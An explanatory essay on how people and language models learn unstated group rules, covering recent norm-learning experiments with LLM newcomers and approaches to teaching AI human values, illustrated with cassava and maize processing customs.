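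A learner often cannot tell a silly rule from an important one, because people pass on rules without their reasons. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) describes experiments in which the first people in a chain learned that an action, such as eating poisonous berries, was unwise, but not whether it was forbidden. By the fourth generation, participants thought the action was forbidden and would be punished. Participants had increasingly passed on bare orders, such as "Don't eat the purple berries!", which others took as rules. Someone who heard only that order could not know whether the berries were poisonous.

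### Joining a group with an invented rule

A newcomer still has to work out what the rules are, whether or not they are useful. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models can do this. Two copies of GPT-5 nano discussed difficult exam questions while following a rule they did not mention. The newcomer was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. If its message followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise they replied "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more over the 50 questions.

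The researchers used 48 rules. Thirty-eight concerned ordinary words, symbols or layout, such as rules to include a check mark, write fewer than 30 words or open with "Great question!" The other ten used invented words, such as rules to write "drendal" instead of "and" or end every message with "klomble". In Collins's terms, knowledge of any of these rules is relational tacit knowledge, because the members could have stated the rule.

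A newcomer that had only a record of its last ten discussions rarely followed the rule and got fewer than 30 per cent of the exam questions right. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, hardly helped. But the newcomer was not told that there might be a rule, only to find "constructive ways to re-establish dialogue" if the others would not engage.

Some models follow unstated customs much more often when given a hint. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) asked eight models to write the next message in 38 group chats, each with an unstated custom, such as answering yes-or-no questions in one word. The models followed the custom in 33 per cent of the chats on average, and in 46 per cent when told that a repeated local pattern might matter. Claude Fable 5 improved from 47 to 82 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 37 to 84 per cent, though a Gemini model did the scoring. Some other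 models did not improve.

### Adding a component that looks for the rule

Wynn and colleagues next had another language model edit the newcomer's drafts, and tried four designs for this editor. The simplest edited each draft to resemble the group's past messages, and on average 61 per cent of the results followed the rule. A second design wrote down the rule and then applied it. This worked 63 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the three models they compared, but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B. A mistake in the written rule would make every message edited to fit it wrong too.

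The third design compared messages the group had accepted with those it had ignored, and the fourth tried to infer what each member thought the rule was. Averaged over all designs, messages followed the rule 69 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B and about 35 per cent with each of the other two models.

These components included the hint that the first newcomer lacked. The second design's instructions, for example, stated that some agents knew a criterion and would be unhelpful to anyone who did not follow it. The improvement therefore does not show that a model needs a separate component to learn such rules. A fairer comparison would use a newcomer with the same hint but no separate component.

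Success also depended heavily on the kind of rule.

| What the rule required | Messages that followed it (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61 |
| Using a word at least a given number of times | 42 |
| Controlling the whole message, such as its length | 32 |
| Replacing an ordinary word with an invented one | 30 |
| Using something an exact number of times | 17 |

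Some of the failures were probably in carrying out the rule, since a model may know that it should use a word exactly twice and still miscount. Others are harder to explain. With the simplest design, Qwen3 8B began its messages with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" only 2 per cent.

### Copying habits along with the rule

Members of real groups also have personal habits that nobody enforces. Wynn and colleagues gave the group's members such habits and measured overimitation as the share of interactions in which the newcomer copied at least one habit. Components that followed the rule more often also copied more habits, and many of them copied habits more often than they followed the rule. In one case the rule was to include a lightning-bolt symbol, but the component also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required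 in every message.

Copying everything can be the safer choice, as with adding ash to maize. Here it is safer because adding a star takes a model almost no effort and breaking the rule cuts it off from the discussion.

The researchers therefore made copying harder by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the group's members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or listing at least twelve numbered steps. The newcomer and its component were both told about the limit. With nearly every design and model, the newcomer followed the rule less often and answered fewer questions correctly. With Gemma 4 31B, both measures fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying. This evidence is indirect, because the sonnets may also have made the real rule harder to spot.

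The set-up gave the models little help in separating rules from habits. In the simplest design, the models were instructed to match the group's way of writing, including its habits. A newcomer that always includes the lightning bolt and the star always gets an answer, so it never learns that the star is unnecessary. Cassava recipes have the same problem when every cook performs every step.

The newcomer could have identified the rule by leaving features out of its messages. If exactly one of four features is required, it could send a message with only two of them, and whether it got an answer would show which pair contained the required one. A second message with only one feature from that pair would then identify it. The newcomer had up to 150 rounds of discussion, but none of the four designs included an instruction to experiment in this way.

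### Why children copy needless actions

In a 2010 study cited by Wynn and colleagues, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson argue that norm learning explains overimitation, the copying of unnecessary steps, better than a mistaken belief that those steps help to produce the result. On this view, a child who sees an adult tap a box before opening it infers that this is how people are supposed to open it. In a later study by Kenward, preschoolers who overimitated also wanted a third party to perform the unnecessary actions.

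Children also copy selectively. Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschoolers copied fewer irrelevant actions when copying had a material cost. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with their models, which did not seem to become more selective when copying had a cost.

The comparison is suggestive, but the children and models did different tasks. An adult who deliberately demonstrates something to a child gives the child a reason to think every action matters, whereas the models read other agents' messages. A fairer test would have people join the same text discussions, with the same word limit and sonnets.

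### Larger models and clearer reactions

Wynn and colleagues tested mostly small models on rules about wording, with silence as the only punishment. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), which shares two authors with that study, used larger models and a different task. A newcomer moves around a simulated place such as a café or shop. The group there enforces one of 50 arbitrary rules, for example about which door to use or how to queue, and anyone who breaks the rule gets a red cross visible to everyone. After 200 steps, the newcomer must complete errands without breaking the rule.

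Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55 per cent of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24 per cent. The small models almost always failed. People did better, at 88 per cent, but this figure counts only the best performance on each of 25 rules.

Li and colleagues also checked for overimitation. They retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight rules it had followed perfectly, this time giving everyone else in the simulation an irrelevant habit. The model still had a perfect score on six of the rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. Not all language models therefore show the indiscriminate copying that Wynn and colleagues found, although this check covered only one model and its easiest rules.

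The larger models had a different weakness. They learned mostly from their own violations, less from other people's, and hardly at all from seeing others behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol once mistakenly inferred a rule that it must keep its distance from members of other social groups. It then saw others break this rule 173 times without punishment, but dropped the rule only after receiving a red cross itself. The human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on a combination of watching others and learning from their own mistakes.

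Real groups often punish people in less obvious ways than a red cross. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put six models in simulated group chats whose members reacted when the model broke an unstated custom. The models apologized or changed their behavior after 80 per cent of direct complaints but only 61 per cent of mocking imitations. These figures may overstate how much the models learned, because an apology does not prove that a model understood what it did wrong.

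### Invented rules and familiar ones

Tests of known taboos, such as CulShield, cannot distinguish what a model infers from what it has memorized. A model cannot have memorized an invented rule, such as a particular group's requirement of "klomble", so following the rule is evidence that it learned something from the group. But some of the invented rules use phrases that models already produce, such as "Great question!", and a model could follow those without learning anything.

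Models also failed in different ways on the two kinds of test. In CulShield, they often recognized a taboo and then helped somebody break it. In the simulated cafés and shops, GPT-5.6 Sol completed its errands without a violation in 91 per cent of trials when the researchers told it the rule, but in 44 per cent when it had to discover the rule. Its main difficulty was finding the rule, so teaching models to apply the norms they already know would probably not solve this problem.

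Every rule in these experiments on language models was arbitrary, so they cannot show whether a model could tell an important rule from a silly one. To test this, researchers could add a rule that prevents delayed harm, as the taboo on poisonous berries did, and enforce it exactly as strictly as the others. They could then ask the model which rule the group should keep if it could enforce only one.

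## What this means for teaching an AI human values

An AI system that tries to learn what people value is like a newcomer who cannot tell protective rules from arbitrary ones. Developers can show it what people write, what they say they prefer, and what they do, but all three kinds of evidence can leave out a benefit that people do not know they are getting.

### What people write

Many stories teach children how to behave, so they are an obvious place to look for values. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has run in an American children's magazine since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each sentence is already labeled as proper or improper behavior. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the characters' names with pronouns,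 and trained several models on half of the sentences.

The best model, a version of Google's early language model BERT, correctly labeled 90.8 per cent of the other half, up from 61.4 per cent before this training. Twenty people who tried the task averaged 81.8 per cent, but the model had an advantage because it had been trained on the comic's standard of good behavior.

The researchers then tried the model on events from *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plots for writers. It labeled 74.1 per cent of them correctly, but its other scores suggest that about three quarters of the events had the same label, so a model that always gave that label would have done about as well. The model's answers still had a correlation of 0.34 with the correct ones, and further training on *Plotto* raised its accuracy to 83.8 per cent.

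Language models have since learned far more about ordinary norms. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, recall a problem that safety researchers posed in 2016. A cleaning robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray phone, and specifying every such distinction seemed hard. A language model can already identify which of the two somebody is likely to want back.

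Writing is especially useful for prohibitions. Frazier and colleagues point out that a value that consists of not doing something is hard to demonstrate. Someone who watches a Fijian woman eat no shark at dinner can't tell from this that shark is forbidden, but could learn it from a story.

Somebody still has to choose the stories. Frazier and colleagues left out older comic strips because manners had changed, and they removed openly racist or misogynistic events from *Plotto*. They could not have learned to do this from the texts alone, which presented the old manners as good. Stories can also leave out the reason for a practice. If a comic strip showed Gallant grating cassava roots and Goofus skipping the work, a model could learn that grating is proper but not what it is for.

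### What people say they prefer

Developers also ask people directly, often by showing them two answers from a model and asking which is better. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain that this method is appealing because judging something can be much easier than doing it. In one experiment, people judged which of two attempts looked more like a backflip, and an AI system learned to do one from about a thousand of these judgements.

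A cook could train a system to make cassava bread in the same way, by comparing loaves. But judging a result is easier than producing it only when the judge can perceive what matters. The cook could judge taste and texture well, but she could not detect cyanide that takes years to cause harm, so the system would learn to make bread that tasted right even if the cyanide was still in it.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that these ratings seldom express what the raters want for themselves. Raters usually answer a narrower question, such as how well a reply follows instructions. A model can learn a standard for that task from their answers, but the standard may not carry over to other tasks.

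### What people do

A system can also learn from behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system starts with a reward, which is a score for each outcome, and looks for the behavior that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with somebody's behavior and looks for the reward that would explain it. To do this, it needs an assumption about how people choose. A common one is

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

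where β is how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and if it is very large, the person nearly always chooses the best option.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, used this method to learn how willing two cultural groups were to share. They recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, to play an online cooking game. Each player had 60 seconds to make onion soups next to a computer-controlled cook who had to walk much farther for onions. Players could help by leaving an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two kitchens, but this took time they could have spent on their own soups.

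In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14, a modest difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Sharing varied far more within each group than between the two, and ethnicity, gender, age and politics together explained only 8 per cent of the variation.

The researchers then trained a separate system on each group's first round. The system trained on Latino players assigned a higher value to an onion lying on the bridge. The researchers also compared the values each system assigned to sharing and cooking in six new kitchens, where helping took more or less effort than before. The system trained on Latino players assigned a higher value to sharing in all six, without further training. This suggests that the systems had learned something more general than a route through one kitchen.

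However, the method learned a group average, which would be a poor guide to many individuals in the group. In a later round, players whom the computer had just helped shared more than they had at first, so one minute of play reflects recent experience as well as lasting values.

The most important limit for cultural practices is that Oliveira and colleagues chose what the reward could depend on, including whether there was an onion on the bridge and whether the other cook was holding one. Without these two features, the systems could not have represented helping directly, and would have had to explain the trips to the bridge in some other way, such as a preference for that part of the kitchen.

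### A cook who does not know about cyanide

A learner that watches someone prepare cassava can make exactly this mistake. Suppose that a cook can use either a long process or the short cut in Henrich's example, which prevents immediate sickness but not slow poisoning. The long process takes four more hours per batch, and she uses it for 98 batches in every 100. If we measure value in hours of work and set β to 1, the formula gives

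value of long process − value of short cut = ln(0.98 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 3.9

The long process is therefore worth 3.9 hours more to her even after subtracting the four hours of work it takes, so its benefits must be worth 7.9 hours to her. We cannot tell from her choices what those benefits are. They could be the taste, pleasure in the work, her neighbors' respect, her family's health, or any mixture of these.

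Now suppose the learner assumes that she knows everything relevant and plans accordingly, but the only outcomes it considers are hours of work, taste and same-day sickness. Both methods prevent same-day sickness, so the learner has to conclude that she spends the 7.9 hours because she prefers the taste or enjoys the work. If it settles on taste, it will recommend the shortcut with a sour flavoring, which seems to give her everything she wants and saves four hours, but would slowly poison the family. If it settles on enjoyment of the work, it may see no point in helping her get a mechanical grater.

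Adding cyanide to the learner's list does not solve the problem if the learner assumes that she knows about cyanide too. It would then conclude that she grates the roots to remove the cyanide. That conclusion is wrong about her reasons, although the learner's advice would protect her family. In other cases the advice would be wrong too. A learner that knew about niacin, and assumed that poor Italian peasants did too, could conclude from their meals of untreated maize that they did not mind getting pellagra.

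A better learner would keep track of what a person believes. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. In another example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. A simple learner would conclude that she likes being vaccinated, but one that knows she believes vaccination prevents flu can infer that she values avoiding the flu.

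De Font-Reaulx calculates the value of a step as whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. If health is the only other thing that matters, this difference is

effect on health = (value of health − value of illness) × (P(health with the step) − P(health without it))

The probabilities are the person's own estimates. Miriam thinks vaccination makes her more likely to stay healthy, so the effect is positive. The cook thinks her family will be equally healthy whether or not she does the work, so the second bracket and the whole effect are 0. Even a learner that knew the cook's mind perfectly would again have to explain her work by taste, labor or custom, because protecting her family from cyanide is not one of her reasons.

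### What it takes to repair the inference

The learner can repair the inference by keeping the cook's values and replacing her probabilities with more accurate ones. Her other behavior, such as nursing sick relatives, can show how much she cares about her family's health. Suppose she would give 20,000 hours of work to save a relative from paralysis, and each batch made with the short cut adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that a relative will be paralyzed. The expected harm per batch is then equivalent to 20,000 × 0.001, or 20 hours of work, which is five times the labor she would save. The learner should advise her to keep the long process or find another that removes as much cyanide.

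This repair adds the assumption that she would want advice based on the facts rather than on her current beliefs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this approach as satisfying a person's informed preferences, meaning what that person would want if they knew more.

The assumption lets the learner overrule what people say they want, which does harm if the learner is wrong about the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for a person who smokes only because they think smoking is nearly harmless. It could help them get cigarettes, as they want, or act on what they would want if they knew the risk.

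The repair also works only if somebody has measured the danger. If nobody has, the learner must guess whether the step protects health, and it might treat the custom's survival as evidence that it does. It would then give some credit to every old custom, including useless and harmful ones.

Behavior alone cannot confirm any of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a learner cannot separate people's values from their mistakes just by looking for the simplest explanation of what they do. For example, changing the sign of β and of every value in the formula leaves the probabilities the same. A cook who prefers the long process and usually chooses what she prefers would behave exactly like one who prefers the shortcut and usually chooses what she likes less. We dismiss the second explanation because of what we already know about people,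 and a learner needs some of that knowledge before it starts.

### A custom that works can still be wrong

A system that correctly identified the function of every custom would still not know which ones to keep, because social approval and disapproval can uphold unjust rules as well as useful ones. Leibo and colleagues note that many societies once treated slavery as appropriate. They also describe how people come to punish whatever they expect others to punish. This can keep a rule in place even if many people privately dislike it, because each of them fears the consequences of objecting. A system that learned from their behavior would wrongly infer that they support the rule.

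Customs can also help a group while burdening some of its members unfairly. Leibo and colleagues cite research finding that women in the United States volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks more often than men, get more requests to do them, and agree more often. The tasks may benefit everyone, but that is no reason for women to do most of them. The danger of cyanide is a good reason to remove it from cassava, but not for women to spend a quarter of their day doing so. Knowing a custom's function can help reduce the burden, because it shows what a machine or a different division of labor would have to achieve.

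Dale and Saad examine a more general challenge to evolved values. They ask the reader to imagine believing that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learning that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true, but the reader would no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values lack justification in the same way, because natural selection shaped them and it favors survival and reproduction rather than moral truth.

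The same reasoning can apply to cultural evolution, but it affects some beliefs much more than others. If families who grate cassava stay healthier and others copy them, the spread of grating is some evidence that it protects health. If a belief that outsiders do not matter helps a group win wars, its spread is evidence that it helps groups win wars, but not evidence about whether outsiders matter.

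Some philosophers object that such arguments would undermine too many of our other beliefs. Others reply that moral truths depend on human attitudes, so the evolutionary origin of those attitudes need not make them mistaken. Dale and Saad leave this dispute open and consider how an AI might react to it. An AI might learn to reject prejudice against animals on the grounds that it comes from tribal instincts, and then reject the special importance of friends and family on the same grounds.

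Dale and Saad advise developers to build systems that change their values too little rather than too much, because a wrong change could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while a right one would not be enough to make a dangerous AI safe. They also want people to be able to correct the system, and want it to seek human approval before any high-stakes action. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed.

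This is a sensible rule for an AI's own values, but it works less well for the customs of the people the AI advises. If a taboo is leaving pregnant women undernourished, doing nothing also harms people. An AI could keep its own values unchanged and still warn people about the taboo.

### Deferring to the custom

Suppose the cooks in a village ask an AI to shorten a method for preparing a local root, and neither they nor the AI can explain all the steps. The AI could defer to the custom, as Henrich's argument for copying on trust suggests.

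On this view, the AI should not drop a step just because the cooks' explanation for it is wrong. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a group that avoids certain plants because it considers them sacred to the gods. If those plants are poisonous, the rule protects people whatever they believe about the gods.

A deferential AI would keep every step until a laboratory test, or a trial long enough to reveal slow harm, showed that the shorter process was safe. This approach makes the most sense when mistakes are serious and hard to notice, and when people still live much as they did when the custom developed.

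Deference to custom works less well when conditions have changed. For example, copying an Amazonian cassava method exactly might not protect a family from cyanide if they eat less fish. Deference also gives too little weight to people whom a custom harms. They endure the harm for longer while an AI waits for proof, so it should ask who would be harmed by each step before it decides how much proof to demand.

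### Asking for reasons

Another answer is that people should understand a custom before they rely on it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives the example of villagers who tie up their canoes in different ways. One uses a single special knot and explains that the tide cannot undo it but a tug on a loop can. A newcomer can judge this explanation immediately, whereas comparing the knots by their results might mean losing a canoe in a storm.

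Knowing the reason for a practice also helps when people have to change it. Arrow-makers wrap sinew around the shaft just below the stone tip. The sinew's main purpose is to stop the shaft from splitting, but an apprentice might think it holds the tip on. If that apprentice runs out of sinew and uses a copper ring instead, the tip will stay on but the shaft will split at the first impact. An apprentice who knew the purpose would choose something that strengthened the shaft, such as a cloth wrap.

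An AI that followed this approach would ask the cooks what each step was for and turn their answers into testable predictions. It should keep investigating after that, because a reason can be true but incomplete. A cook who rested cassava mash only for the taste could replace the wait with a flavoring, much as the apprentice replaced the sinew with copper.

Leibo and colleagues give two more grounds for caution. People often think of reasons only after they have acted, so their explanations may have little to do with why they acted. Communities also differ in what they accept as a good reason. An AI that dropped every step nobody could justify to its satisfaction would have stopped adding ash to maize. The canoe and arrow examples support looking for reasons before changing a practice, but they do not show that a practice without a known reason is useless.

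### Starting from evolved needs

A different approach is to define human values as the preferences and moral feelings that people share because of their evolutionary history. Evolutionary psychology, which studies how natural selection shaped the mind, could then help an AI identify these. It could also help explain when people's wants mislead them. A taste for sugar and fat, for instance, was useful when both were scarce but can now lead to diabetes and heart disease.

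A learner that knew which needs people share could assume that the cook wants healthy children, even if it had never seen her care for a sick child. People make such inferences all the time. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom.

Before changing the village's process, an AI that took this approach would ask which basic needs each step might serve, such as nutrition, protection from disease or cooperation with neighbors. It would then check whether the shorter process would still meet them. It would avoid changes that people could not reverse. If a custom satisfied an old craving at the expense of people's health, the AI would discuss with them what they would want after thinking it over.

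However, very different societies can meet the same needs, so shared needs leave many questions open. Evolved psychology also includes a readiness to favor one's own group, and Dale and Saad's challenge applies to anyone who treats evolved feelings as a guide to what is right. Evolutionary explanations for feelings are also easier to invent than to test, so an AI that was good at inventing them could attribute almost any custom to a basic need.

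### Practices and roles

Some researchers think that an AI should learn what people value as part of their practices and social roles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor foundation for value learning because people form them from deeper values and social norms, and because preferences adapt to circumstances, including oppressive ones. They propose that an AI should instead meet the standards of its role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them.

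For an assistant, these standards would include admitting uncertainty, recognizing that some choices are hard, respecting the person's values without manipulating them, and taking other people into account. An assistant helping a single cook would tell her what it knew about the root, say which steps it could not explain, remind her that children would eat the food too, and leave the decision to her. An AI advising a health ministry would have a stronger duty to warn the public about a dangerous shortcut.

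Leibo and colleagues likewise reject a single standard of behavior for every setting. They doubt that all of humanity shares a hidden goal for an AI to discover, and think societies hold together because they have ways of settling disputes. On their account, an AI should find out how the village makes such decisions and who would lose from a change. They add that small groups can try new rules without risking the whole society, and others can adopt the ones that succeed. A few households might test the shorter process first, as long as somebody measured the poison in their food instead of waiting to see whether anyone got sick.

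*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends this line of work to institutions, and proposes aligning them together with AI systems using "thick" models of value. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "generous" and "cruel" do. A cook's idea of proper bread is thick because it includes how she should make the bread as well as how it should taste. A learner that recorded only which loaf she preferred would lose that information.

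This approach fits the cook's own understanding better than a model in which she loves grating, because she makes bread the way a good cook in her village does. But the approach depends on who has a say in the standards, and the most powerful people in a village may speak for everyone else. Fair negotiation also cannot reveal a fact that no participant knows, so every cook in the village could freely agree on a process that left dangerous amounts of cyanide in the bread. The standards for an AI adviser would therefore have to include a duty to find out what a step does before helping anyone to drop it.
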